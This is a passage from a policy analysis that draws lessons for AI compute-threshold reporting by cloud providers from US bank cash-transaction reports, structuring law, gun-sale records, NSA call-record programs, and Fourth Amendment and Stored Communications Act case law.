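FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a CTR takes about eight minutes, which GAO converted to a cost of about $3.40 per report. At that rate, the 20.9 million reports from fiscal year 2023 cost about $71 million and took 2.8 million hours of work. Three of the bank and credit union representatives interviewed thought the estimate was reasonable. Others put the cost higher, at $10 to $81 per report, because managers and compliance specialists review what tellers enter. At $81 the total would be $1.7 billion, but nobody has shown that this figure is typical.

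Large banks still rarely use the exemptions that should have cut these costs. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2008) urged banks to use them more, at a time when filings were over 15 million a year, and FinCEN then loosened some of the conditions. But to exempt an unlisted business, a bank has to document that it qualifies, work out how much of its revenue comes from ineligible activities and review the exemption every year. A bank that gets this wrong has broken the law, whereas an unnecessary CTR costs it a few dollars and carries no risk. A cloud provider would have the same reason to report a customer when in doubt.

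The listed-company exemption is easier to use but covers few customers. About 6,000 companies trade on the two main US exchanges, and the CTRs from 2023 name nearly 11 million businesses.

Much of what banks enter on currency transaction reports goes unused. FinCEN added fields for gender and industry code after law enforcement officials said they would help with searches. Banks enter the customer's gender on 77% of forms, but about 60% of agencies rarely or never use it, and three quarters rarely or never use the industry code. Commerce's 2024 list for cloud providers, which runs from payment details to four years of security breaches, was also based on what officials thought they might want. It would be worth checking after a year or two which items anyone had used.

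Currency transaction reports also burden customers. Bank staff said people asked for identification sometimes refuse or walk out, especially if they are employees depositing someone else's money. In a 2021 federal survey, privacy was the third most common reason people gave for not having a bank account. Most of the think tanks and privacy groups interviewed opposed collecting personal details on legal transactions, and two warned that the database could be used for surveillance.

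### A threshold from 1972

Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 reporting threshold for inflation. Keeping its original purchasing power would have required raising it to about $72,880 by 2023, so the threshold is now about a seventh of its original level in real terms. Filings rose 62% between 2002 and 2023 even as people moved from cash to cards.

If the reporting threshold had kept up with inflation, institutions would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have cut the 2023 total by 65%, to about 7.3 million. GAO concluded that FinCEN could raise the threshold or widen exemptions to reduce the number of unused reports without making CTRs less valuable to investigators.

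The IRS's criminal investigators disagreed, and they have a point. Agencies open a larger share of the reports on big transactions, 3.4% of those above $50,000 against 2.2% of the rest. But small transactions are so common that reports on $20,000 or less make up more than half of all those opened. A $20,000 threshold would have removed 65% of the filings and most of the reports that agencies open. How much investigators would lose depends on how easily they could find the same facts in SARs or bank records. An estimated 76% of agencies said a higher threshold would hurt their work, though agencies that pay nothing for the reports have little reason to want fewer.

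Congress had asked Treasury to review the threshold and report back by January 2022, but Treasury missed the deadline. FinCEN accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, but GAO still lists them all as open. In September 2026 Bessent said that Treasury was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

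Bills in both houses of Congress would raise the reporting threshold to $30,000. Judging by the auditors' numbers, that would cut filings by 65% to 90%. The House bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026), gives Treasury 180 days to make the change and requires it to update the amount every five years. A House committee sent it to the full chamber in March 2026. The Senate's STREAMLINE Act, from October 2025, was still in committee in June 2026, according to BillTrack50's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025). The American Bankers Association wants a threshold of at least $30,000 and points out that banks file one CTR a year for every 16 Americans. Neither bill appears to have become law by the end of 2026, and both lapse when the current Congress ends in early January.

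FinCEN has lowered the threshold in some places. The Bank Secrecy Act lets it require extra reporting from businesses in a particular area for up to 180 days at a time. In March 2025 it used this power against Mexican drug cartels, requiring check cashers, currency exchanges and similar businesses in 30 ZIP codes in California and Texas to report cash transactions above $200. A federal court temporarily blocked the order. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases new southwest border geographic targeting order* (2025) describes the replacement order, which covered transactions from $1,000 to $10,000 and gave businesses 30 days to file instead of 15.

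FinCEN has kept renewing its geographic targeting order for money services businesses. The version issued in September 2026 covers parts of Texas and New Mexico until March 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses*. Businesses also have to verify customers' identities and keep the records for five years. A regulator of AI training could use a similar order to lower a compute threshold for a few months, for a particular region or type of chip, without rewriting the general rule. The court's reaction to the $200 version suggests the regulator would have to choose the threshold with some care.

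### Structuring

Structuring, or splitting up a cash transaction to prevent a report, has been a federal crime since the 1986 law, whether it is done at one bank or several. A customer who deposits $9,000 at each of three banks on the same day does not trigger a CTR, since each bank counts only its own transactions. But if he did it to avoid a report, he has committed a crime, even if he earned the money honestly.

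In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered how much a defendant has to know to be convicted of splitting up cash transactions to avoid a bank report. Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino in 1988 and returned a week later with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino would have to report any cash payment over $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. The casino lent him a limousine and an employee, and he went from bank to bank buying checks for less than $10,000 each. He knew that banks had to report larger amounts. A jury convicted him.

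The Supreme Court reversed Ratzlaf's conviction by five votes to four. The statute punished only "willful" violations, so the majority held that the government had to prove both that he was avoiding a report and that he knew structuring was illegal. The majority did not think splitting up a payment was so obviously wrong that anyone doing it must know it was a crime. Congress changed the law later that year, and prosecutors no longer have to prove that a defendant knew structuring was illegal. They still have to prove that the defendant knew about the reporting rule and meant to evade it. One federal agency opposes a higher threshold partly because it expects to have more trouble proving that a suspect knew the new threshold.

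The change made it easy to break the law by accident, or nearly so. Many of the bank staff interviewed for the 2024 audit said that customers who learn that a large deposit means extra questions sometimes take back part of the money and deposit it later. The bank then has to file a SAR on the customer, even though they only wanted to avoid paperwork.

Some people lost their savings this way. Under civil forfeiture, the government can seize property it connects to a crime without convicting the owner. In 2013 the IRS took nearly $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Iowa and regularly made deposits of less than $10,000. She said her mother had told her that smaller deposits saved the bank trouble. Prosecutors never charged her with a crime, and they dropped their claim to her money in late 2014 after newspapers reported the case.

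Her case was not unusual. In 2017 the Treasury inspector general who oversees the IRS reviewed a sample of structuring seizures and found that the money was legal in about nine cases out of ten. By then the IRS had said it would stop seizing legally earned money in cases that involved only structuring. In 2019 Congress passed a similar limit, which allows the IRS to seize funds for structuring only if they came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime.

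A compute threshold would also need a rule against splitting, and the banking cases show what to avoid. Developers divide their work among cloud providers for ordinary reasons, such as price or a shortage of chips at one company. A developer that uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP at each of two providers to train one model may not be thinking about a reporting threshold. An offense that required proof of intent to avoid the report would not penalize that developer for splitting its work, and neither would a duty on developers to report their own combined use. The duty would be easier to enforce because nobody would have to prove a motive.

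A developer that stops training at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to avoid a report has trained a smaller model and, like a customer who never has more than $9,000, hasn't structured anything. If a law treated every run slightly below the threshold as suspicious, honest companies would have to explain themselves to officials for doing less than the law allowed.

### Where cash and computing part ways

Financial institutions file about 39 currency transaction reports (CTRs) a minute, while forecasts suggest that only a few dozen models a year would cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The strongest complaint about CTRs, that nobody looks at them, would hardly apply to so few compute reports.

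Investigators value currency transaction reports because there are so many of them. They search millions of entries for a name and sometimes find an account they hadn't known about. Compute threshold reports would number a few dozen and name the best-known AI developers, so officials would gain very little from searching them. The benefit would have to come from the questions officials then asked the developer, and asking those requires technical staff more than a database.

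Cash is also easier to measure than compute. A teller can count a deposit, so a bank doesn't have to decide how to treat a customer who has probably crossed the $10,000 threshold. Two honest estimates of a training run's size can differ by a factor of two. With errors that large, a bank might report a $6,000 deposit as $12,000 and fail to report a $15,000 deposit because it was counted as $7,500.

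The time scales also differ. A bank totals each business day separately, so it can apply its threshold with little information about earlier days. A cloud provider needs at least a year's total for every customer. In this respect, a compute threshold requires more standing information about ordinary customers than the CTR does, although that information is a number of chip-hours rather than an identity document.

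A late report also matters less in banking. Investigators use CTRs to trace money from crimes that have usually already happened, so a 15-day wait does little to hinder them, and nobody expects the report to stop a deposit. The same delay is too long for a regulator that wants to check a developer's security before a model is finished, since the largest clusters could finish a run before the report was due.

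Cash is anonymous, so the most valuable information on a CTR is often the name of the person who carried the cash. A cloud provider already knows the name of a developer that rents 25,000 chips, because the developer signed a contract. A compute threshold report adds how much computing the developer used and for what purpose. Identity matters mainly when a front company signed the contract, and then an identity check is only as reliable as the provider's information about who owns the customer.

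Banking's exemptions would be a poor model for compute reporting. FinCEN lets banks skip reports on listed companies and is now considering giving more weight to how long someone has been a customer, because a well-known business that handles a lot of cash usually has ordinary reasons for it. Among cloud customers, the well-known businesses train the largest models. A compute law with the same exemption would require no report on a listed developer that rented 200,000 chips but would require one on a startup that rented 25,000.

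A fixed compute threshold would go out of date much sooner than the banking one. Prices took 51 years to rise sevenfold, so Treasury could ignore the problem for decades, and the result was some unnecessary paperwork. Kumar and Manning forecast that the number of models above 10^26 FLOP will grow more than sevenfold in just three years. Inflation always leads to more reports on smaller sums, so the House bill can correct for it by raising the threshold regularly. Regular increases wouldn't work for a compute threshold, because better algorithms are a reason to lower it and cheaper chips are a reason to raise it.

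Suspicious activity reporting would only partly carry over from banks to cloud providers. A teller can notice that a customer is nervous, or that a small laundromat takes in $40,000 a week. A cloud provider that has promised not to look at its customers' code has less information, but it can still notice that a customer described its work as web hosting but rented 5,000 linked AI chips, or that three new accounts with the same payment card each stopped just short of an identity check. A duty to report these customers would cover some of the people who deliberately stay below a compute threshold. It would also give providers the same incentive banks have to file whenever they are unsure, because filing an unnecessary report is less risky than missing a necessary one.

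## Event reports on gun sales and company-held phone records

Banks send the US government about 20 million currency reports a year, which it keeps in one searchable database. For gun sales and phone calls, Congress has tried harder to leave records about ordinary people with private companies. Gun dealers keep the form each buyer fills in and must report only certain purchases. Phone companies keep their customers' call records, and from late 2015 the National Security Agency (NSA) needed a court order for each target to collect them.

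### Forms that stay in the gun shop

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires licensed dealers to record every sale and keep the records on their premises. The main record, Form 4473, gives the buyer's name and the gun's type, model and serial number. GAO's *Firearms Data* (2016) explains that the law was meant to let investigators trace guns used in crimes while dealers, rather than the government, held the records.

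In 1978 the federal agency now called the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) proposed that dealers also report most of their transactions every quarter. The reports would have left out the names and addresses of retail buyers, but opponents still saw the reports as a first step toward registering guns. Congress blocked the proposal and barred the agency from spending money on centralizing dealers' records. It renewed the ban every year until it made the ban permanent in 2011.

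A 1986 law went further by barring any new rule that would require dealers to transfer these records to a government facility or that would set up a system for registering guns, owners or sales. A regulator that wants periodic reports on cloud customers might meet similar resistance, even if it promises to leave out names.

Congress has refused a central registry of ordinary guns but accepted one for a narrow class of especially dangerous weapons. ATF runs the registry, which covers machine guns and other weapons regulated under the National Firearms Act, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022).

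### Two handguns in five days

A gun dealer must report selling two or more pistols or revolvers to the same unlicensed person within five consecutive business days. Under ATF regulations, the dealer must send two copies of the report to ATF and one to state or local police by the close of business that day. Since 2011, dealers in Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas have also had to report multiple sales of certain semiautomatic rifles. ATF treats a multiple purchase as a possible sign of trafficking, especially if police recover one of the guns soon afterwards.

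The dealer can easily produce this event report from a standing record. Every buyer has filled in a form, so the dealer only has to compare a new sale with the last few days' forms. A cloud provider that identifies only its largest customers would have no such record to check.

However, each dealer counts only its own sales, so someone who buys one pistol at each of two shops on the same day triggers no report. Buying one on a Monday and another at the same shop the following Monday doesn't trigger a report either. Federal law doesn't require private sellers to keep any records.

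By May 2016 ATF's database of these reports covered almost 9 million guns. ATF's policy was to delete a buyer's name after two years unless police had asked it to trace the gun, but GAO found that the agency had kept more than 10,000 names too long. ATF also kept a scanned image of each original report indefinitely, and agents could request the image to recover a deleted name. A deletion rule for reports on AI developers would have to cover such copies too.

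### Tracing one gun

When police recover a gun, they can send its maker and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center in West Virginia. Staff there then:

1. check ATF's own systems, including the reports of multiple sales;
2. if they find no match, ask the manufacturer which distributor bought the gun;
3. ask the distributor which dealer bought it;
4. ask the dealer for the buyer's name.

Each company has 24 hours to answer a trace request. If the manufacturer, distributor and dealer all use their full time, the trace takes three days. It normally identifies only the first retail buyer, who may have sold the gun years ago.

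ATF completed 372,992 gun traces in fiscal year 2015. About 68% identified a retail dealer or a buyer. Some of the others failed because the police had not described the gun well enough.

Some companies received more than 100 trace requests a day and asked for a faster method. Since 1995 ATF has offered them a system called Access 2000. A manufacturer, importer or wholesaler uploads its sales records to a server on its own premises, and ATF staff can search that server by serial number at any hour. By April 2016, 35 companies had joined, with records on about 290 million guns. Staff used the system for 35% of the traces they completed in 2015. GAO accepted it as consistent with the ban on centralizing records because each company keeps control of its records and can withdraw at any time, and staff must search each company's server separately.

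Access 2000 shows that searches of company-held records don't have to be slow. A cloud provider could run a similar server that accepted a customer's identifier and returned only that customer's total FLOP for the past year. Officials would still need to know which customer to ask about and which providers it used.

### The records of dealers that close

A dealer that closes without a successor must send its records to ATF within 30 days. By 2016 ATF was receiving about 1.9 million records a month and held some 297 million images of them. Staff used these images in 36% of the traces they completed in 2015, even though the system was built around records held by dealers.

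ATF made this store hard to search to stay within the law. Staff scanned paper forms as images, without converting the words into searchable text, and turned electronic files into images too. To trace a gun, they looked up the dealer's license number, narrowed the search by date and read through the pages, sometimes thousands of them. Staff can now search the records by serial number but not by name, according to *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons, 2026), an article published by the gun-control group Everytown.

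Gun-rights groups, including the National Rifle Association, have long warned that ATF could use these records as a registry, and that a registry would lead to confiscation. Parsons calls the fear unfounded, citing ATF director Robert Cekada, who told senators in 2026 that the agency takes care to keep the records unsearchable by name.

GAO also concluded that ATF's collection of closed dealers' records was legal, because a statute requires dealers to send in their records when they close and ATF can't run a text search for buyers. The history supports this conclusion. The 1986 law that banned a registry also wrote that requirement into statute, and Congress dropped a Senate provision that would have stopped ATF from keeping the records in one place.

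The gun-rights groups still have a reasonable worry. An official with a true registry could enter a person's name and see which guns that person had bought. ATF can't search the closed dealers' records this way, but the obstacles are a file format and a few legal provisions. Text-recognition software could make the records searchable, and a later Congress could repeal the provisions.

ATF has also broken the ban on centralizing records. From 2000 to March 2016, it kept Access 2000 records from closed companies on a single server of its own, which GAO found illegal. A regional program from 2007 to 2009 also broke the ban. Senator Grassley, who had asked for the audit, wrote that the breaches called ATF's adherence to the law into question. The breaches didn't amount to a national list of gun owners, since the server held mostly sales between businesses, but ATF took years to correct them.

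In May 2026 ATF proposed in the Federal Register to limit how long anyone keeps these records, to either 20 or 30 years. Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on “Firearm Records Retention Periods”* (2026), which opposes the change, points out that dealers still in business could then destroy older records and ATF would have to destroy its own. ATF hopes to reduce the volume of records and ease concerns about a registry. It argues that older records account for a shrinking share of traces, and that an old gun has often changed hands privately since its first sale. Parsons replies that more than 50,000 traces in 2025 still relied on closed dealers' records over 20 years old. Neither argument shows how many of those traces helped solve a crime, which matters more than their share or number.

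Until 1985, gun dealers had to keep their records permanently. They then had to keep them for only 20 years, until the permanent requirement returned in 2022. Lengthening the period doesn't restore forms that dealers have already destroyed, so a brief relaxation can do lasting damage to a system that relies on companies' files.

A law on cloud customer records would also have to specify who takes a provider's files when it goes out of business. If nobody takes them, investigators lose them. If the regulator takes them, it gradually builds the central store the law was supposed to avoid. An independent custodian could hold them instead, at some extra cost.

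### The NSA's copy of the phone records

The NSA first collected phone records centrally, then moved away from that approach. Under section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ordered certain phone companies to hand over nearly all their call records and renewed the orders about every 90 days. A call record shows which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. According to *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, published by the watchdog group POGO, a single order to AT&T or Verizon could cover more than 100 million people.

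Like the argument for standing customer records, the argument for collecting all call records was that nobody can know in advance which ones will matter. The NSA kept its own copy of the records for five years, so it could start from a suspect's number, search several companies' records together and look back at old calls.

In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama concluded that the program "was not essential to preventing attacks", as quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposed the program. A month later the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent federal agency, reported that it knew of no threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Bamzai and Nitze, in *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*, recall that the board split three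 to two on key findings about the program's value.

### A court order for each target

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. To get records, the government had to show the court reasonable suspicion that a particular phone number or other identifier was linked to international terrorism. The companies then supplied records of the target's calls and the calls of everyone the target had been in contact with.

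The Act didn't require companies to keep call records for any set time. A separate federal rule makes them keep long-distance billing records for 18 months, less than the five years the NSA kept its records. Investigators who identified a suspect two years after an important call might therefore find no record of it.

In 2018, the NSA still received more than 434 million phone records from only 11 targets, according to FCW, a news outlet that covers federal technology. Some records were duplicates, and together they involved over 19 million phone numbers. POGO notes that orders from late 2017, a year with 40 targets, may have contributed to the 2018 total. Even if all 51 targets from both years contributed, the average would be about 8.5 million records and 370,000 phone numbers per target.

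The second step in the search explains much of this growth. If a suspect has been in contact with 100 numbers, and each of those with 100 others, the search returns about 10,000 numbers. If one of the first 100 is a bank's helpline, the total could be far higher. The companies held the original records, but the NSA still built a large collection of copies.

Some of the data were also wrong. In 2018 the NSA found that it had received records it had no authority to collect. It couldn't reliably separate them from the rest, so it deleted everything it had collected under the Act since 2015. According to a separate statement in PCLOB's later report, the errors recurred despite considerable effort to fix them, which suggests how complex it is to use companies' business records for intelligence. Cloud providers' usage records also come largely from billing, so a regulator would need to test them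 before relying on them and know how to remove a bad batch.

The NSA's call records program cost more than $100 million over about three years. Setzer (2020) reports in *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail* that the board found the NSA had cited call records in only 15 intelligence reports from 2015 to 2019, at nearly $7 million each. Only two gave the FBI information it didn't already have. In one case agents vetted a person and took no further action, and in the other they opened a foreign intelligence investigation.

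The NSA suspended the program in early 2019 over the compliance problems. The Trump administration asked Congress to renew it permanently, but senior members of both parties wanted to end it, and the power lapsed in March 2020.

The bulk program had also produced little, so the disappointing results can't be blamed simply on leaving the records with the companies. Call records may have been a weak way to find terrorists investigators didn't already know about. Usage records are more direct evidence of what an AI regulator wants to find, because a large training run has to use many chips, whereas a terrorist's phone calls can look like anyone else's.

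A cloud law could still repeat the mistake of letting requests spread from one customer to the next. A request for how much computing one developer used can be answered with a single number, but a request for the files of everyone who shares a reseller with that developer could cover 400 unrelated companies. A law could require officials to justify each additional company separately. This would slow an investigation into a network of front companies, but it would keep the government from copying most of the provider's files.

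## Constitutional limits on reports and on provider records

Congress chose to leave gun-sale and phone records with private companies; the Supreme Court had never ruled that it had to. The Constitution puts few limits on what the government can make a company write down, and more on what officials can then take. A standing customer record therefore raises almost no constitutional problem until officials ask to see it, while a compulsory report has to be lawful from the start. In most disputes, though, courts have looked mainly at what the information reveals and whom it belongs to. Cloud customers have strong constitutional protection for the code and data they store, but very little for a count of their chip-hours, however the count reaches the government.

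### Bank records and hotel registers

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge issues only if there is good reason to expect that the search will find that evidence.

Soon after the Bank Secrecy Act passed, a bank, a bankers' association, the American Civil Liberties Union and several depositors challenged it. They argued that a bank forced to copy its customers' checks was seizing them on the government's behalf. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three, reasoning that the bank was already a party to each transaction and so took nothing from the customer by keeping a copy. Officials could see the copy only through existing legal process, such as a subpoena (a formal demand for documents or testimony).

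The Court also upheld the banks' duty to report large cash transactions, reasoning that companies have no general right to do business in secret and that the reports covered a limited set of relevant facts. It didn't decide whether a depositor could object to a report, because none of the depositors in the case claimed to have made a reportable transaction. Two of the six justices in the majority warned that a much wider reporting duty would trouble them, since people's financial dealings can reveal their activities and beliefs. A report that a company has used 10^26 FLOP doesn't reveal such personal information.

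In *United States v. Miller* (1976), agents investigating an illegal whiskey distillery had obtained Mitch Miller's checks and deposit slips from his banks, using subpoenas that he said were invalid. The Supreme Court held that he had no reasonable expectation of privacy in papers he had voluntarily given to a bank, whose employees saw them in the ordinary course of business, even though federal law had required the bank to keep them. This rule is called the third-party doctrine, and in 1979 the Court applied it to the phone numbers a person dials.

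Under *Shultz* and *Miller* together, the government can require a company to keep a file and then obtain it without a warrant, which helps the case for a law on standing customer records. The reasoning fits a cloud identity file less well than a check, though, because a bank has to handle checks to do its job, while a cloud provider can rent out a server without seeing the customer's passport. If the law makes every provider ask for a passport, customers hardly hand it over by choice.

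Developers that have to report on themselves have even weaker constitutional grounds for objecting. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Court let the Federal Trade Commission require salt companies to report how they were complying with an order. An agency can make such a demand if it has the legal authority, the demand isn't too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. A quarterly notice of planned training runs would probably meet this test easily. Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal, which set no limit on how many follow-up questions officials could ask, would be easier to challenge as too indefinite.

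A provider has its own constitutional rights when officials demand its records. Los Angeles required hotels to record details about each guest, keep the register for 90 days and show it to any police officer on demand. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection requirement 5–4 because a hotel owner who refused could be jailed without first getting a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. Nobody in the case challenged the duty to keep the register. The Court added that the city could use an administrative subpoena, which an official can issue without showing that a crime has probably occurred, as long as the owner can contest it before facing a penalty.

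A cloud law could likewise require providers to keep records and let them challenge requests for those records. Federal inspectors have more freedom with gun dealers, whose shops they can enter without a warrant. The Supreme Court has recognized only four industries (liquor, guns, mining and junkyards) as so closely regulated that owners should expect warrantless inspections. Hotels didn't qualify in *Patel*, and cloud companies probably wouldn't either, because they have operated with far less federal supervision than gun dealers.

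### Phone locations and the limits of the third-party doctrine

In 2018, the Supreme Court declined to extend the third-party doctrine to phone location records. Investigators had obtained records from phone companies showing which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to around the time of several robberies. In *Carpenter v. United States*, the Court held five to four that getting seven days of these records was a search, which normally requires a warrant. It reasoned that the records tracked a person's movements almost everywhere, and that people could avoid creating them only by giving up their phones. The Court left its rulings on bank records and dialed numbers in place, and said it wasn't considering techniques that involve foreign affairs or national security.

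In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court had to decide how far *Carpenter* extended. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, police obtained a "geofence" warrant, which orders a company to identify phones that were near a place at a given time. Google first supplied anonymous location data for 19 phones that had been within 150 meters of the credit union during a particular hour. Police then got two hours of movements for nine of those phones, and finally the names linked to three, including Okello Chatrie's.

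On June 29, 2026, the Court held by six votes to three that police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five of the six, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The majority rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data were too little to count as a search and that Chatrie gave up his privacy when he let Google record his location. It sent the question of whether the warrant made the search lawful back to the court of appeals.

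Cloud customers will probably rely most on the Supreme Court majority's comparison of the location data to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. Training code, data sets and model weights are also files that customers keep on a provider's machines. But the majority repeated that bank records and dialed numbers are different, and a bill for chip-hours looks much more like a bank record.

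Justice Gorsuch, the sixth vote, instead asked whether the data were Chatrie's property. He noted that users could edit, export and delete them, and that Google's terms called them "your" information. Cloud contracts usually give customers similar control over their content, but billing records belong to the provider. Both approaches therefore lead to much the same result for a cloud customer.

| Information | Closest precedent | What the Constitution probably requires |
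|---|---|---|
| Chips, hours and FLOP totals | Bank records in *Miller* | No warrant |
| Names, owners and payment details | Bank records in *Miller*; hotel registers in *Patel* | No warrant, but a chance for the provider to object |
| Login addresses with dates and times | Between *Miller* and *Chatrie* | Probably no warrant, but less certain for a long history of one person |
| Code, training data and model weights | Emails and documents as described in *Chatrie* | A warrant |

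The login history is the item on Commerce's 2024 list most open to challenge. Lower courts have generally held that people have no expectation of privacy in an internet address, but the Google service in *Chatrie* used internet addresses as one of its sources. A log of 200 engineers connecting from an office reveals little about any of them. But if a freelancer logs in by phone from home in the morning and from somebody else's apartment at night, a log kept for years would reveal part of what the Court has just protected, though much less precisely. A law limited to a threshold duty could avoid the question by leaving out login histories.

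Some of the justices' arguments could eventually extend protection to bank-style records. Gorsuch asked why bank records should count as shared with a third party if location data do not, and whether the majority meant to give the third-party doctrine "a quiet burial". In dissent, Justice Alito predicted that the decision would protect more and more of the sensitive information that companies hold. So far, lower courts have continued to apply the doctrine. The lawyer William Fallon points to *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records. That decision came before *Chatrie*, and other courts may now be less willing to follow it.

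A question such as "which customers used more than 10^26 FLOP?" works like a geofence warrant, because officials start with an event and ask a company for names. Asking it should still be lawful, since the provider only has to search its own bills. The legal problem would come from follow-up requests. Justice Jackson noted in her concurrence that the police first wanted more data on all 19 phones and narrowed the request to nine only because Google insisted. The warrant gave them no criteria for choosing. A compute law could avoid that problem by listing the follow-up questions officials may ask without going to a judge.

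### Counting chips and opening files

Officials might try to avoid the warrant requirement by making the provider examine a customer's files and report what it finds. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that this would often be unconstitutional, but that the government can require reports of plain usage figures. She compares those figures to the phone numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business.

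The Fourth Amendment restricts a company's searches of customers' files only when the company acts as the government's agent. It doesn't apply when a company searches for its own reasons, even if the company then tells the police. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse images that they find, but doesn't require them to search, so several appeals courts have treated the companies' scanning as private. In one case, Facebook only had to state that it had a business purpose. A cloud provider that opened customers' training data only because a compute law required it to could hardly claim a business purpose, especially after promising customers that it wouldn't look.

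Lu thinks Commerce's 2024 proposal would not have made providers into government agents, because they would have had to report only what they knew. This is a little generous, since the proposal would not have excused deliberate ignorance and would have required each provider to describe its detection tools to Commerce. A judge could reasonably see those terms as pressure to search. But the pressure would matter only if the tools read customers' files, because checking a bill doesn't search anything that belongs to the customer.

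If a company's employee has already looked at a file, the government can usually look at it without a warrant. Appeals courts disagree about files that only software has flagged. Lu explains that two courts have let investigators open them without a warrant and two have not. One of the courts that allowed it relied on how accurately Google's software recognized known images. Workload classifiers are much less reliable, reaching 95% accuracy in favorable tests. A flag from one of them would be a weak justification for opening a customer's files without a warrant, although officials could still ask the customer what it was doing.

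Lu, writing before *Chatrie*, put a good deal of weight on encryption, arguing that encrypting files is the digital equivalent of locking a briefcase. The law professor Orin Kerr had argued the opposite in 2001, comparing encryption to writing in code or a foreign language, neither of which the Fourth Amendment had historically protected. The dispute now matters less, because Chatrie was entitled to protection even though Google could read his location data. Customers with unencrypted code have a stronger claim than they did when Lu wrote, and those who use encryption have at least as strong a claim as before.

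Providers could also ask for permission in their terms of service. Courts have split on whether customers who accept such terms give up their rights, partly because few people read them. But a developer signing a contract for 70 million chip-hours has lawyers who read it, so a clause allowing the provider to report the developer's usage would probably hold. A clause letting the provider open the developer's training data might also hold, but few developers would sign it.

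Lu's distinction between business records and customer content is clear at the extremes but less clear in between. Network traffic, power use and memory readings come from the provider's own equipment, so they should count as business records. But readings detailed enough to reveal how a model was built would come close to customer content. A law could require a daily average of chip utilization, which is enough to count FLOP and reveals almost nothing about the model.

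Lu also accepts that this approach has a drawback, because the information easiest to collect lawfully isn't the best evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

### The Stored Communications Act

The clearest difference between reports and provider-held records comes from a statute. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 covers companies that offer the public computer storage or processing, a description that fits cloud providers well. It forbids them to knowingly give the government a record about a customer unless one of its exceptions applies, even if the provider is willing. The level of legal process depends on what officials want:

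| What officials want | What they normally need |
|---|---|
| Name, address, session times, length and type of service, network addresses, means of payment | A subpoena |
| Other records about the customer | A court order based on specific facts showing that the records matter to a criminal investigation, or a warrant |
| The contents of the customer's files | In practice, a warrant |

In the earlier example of the hospital attack, investigators could subpoena most of what the provider knew about who rented the server. The Act doesn't require providers to collect this information, but investigators can make them preserve existing records for 90 days, and extend that once, while seeking the subpoena or order. Congress would therefore need to add little beyond a duty to keep records to make a system of provider-held records work.

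Part of the usage total in a provider's event report might count as session times or type of service, but the FLOP figure itself probably falls in the second row. Officials can get a court order for that kind of record only if it is relevant to a criminal investigation, and training a large model isn't a crime. Requiring providers to send such reports routinely would conflict with the Act unless Congress wrote an exception.

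Congress has exempted some reports from privacy laws before. The Stored Communications Act has an exception for reports of child sexual abuse images, and the 1978 law protecting bank records, passed in response to *Miller*, exempts reports that other federal rules require. An agency can't create an exception to the Stored Communications Act by regulation. Commerce's 2024 cloud proposal relied on the president's emergency powers, and whether those powers could override the Act was open to dispute. Allison and Triolo warned more broadly that heavy use of emergency powers could provoke a court challenge and weaken the US sanctions that depend on the same powers.

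Some disclosures need no new exception. The Act lets a provider disclose records with the customer's consent, so the reporting clause in a large developer's contract would help here too. The Act doesn't stop developers from reporting their own training runs. It also lets providers share records, though not the contents of files, with anyone other than a government. Seferis and Fist's plan to detect split workloads would therefore be easier to carry out if providers pooled their data with each other instead of sending it to a regulator.

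### Customers in other countries

Commerce's 2024 proposal was aimed at foreign customers, who have the weakest constitutional protection. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't apply when American agents searched a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico without a warrant. The Court has not decided whether the same rule applies when a foreigner abroad keeps records on a server in the United States. Congress assumed that it does in 2008, when it let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without individual warrants. Appeals courts have upheld that program.

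A French developer that rents chips in Virginia can't count on the Fourth Amendment, even for its training data. It would also struggle to raise a free-speech claim, because the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside US territory have no rights under the Constitution. A foreign student in Ohio on a visa does have rights, but Commerce's proposal treated everyone located in the United States as a US person, so it wouldn't have covered that student.

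Foreign customers still get some protection indirectly, because their provider is an American company and can insist on a review of any demand for records before it complies, as the hotel owners did. They also have some protection under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which includes the Stored Communications Act. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the wider act protected a foreign citizen's emails on a US server. A foreign developer's best argument against handing over its usage records therefore rests on a statute, which Congress could amend.

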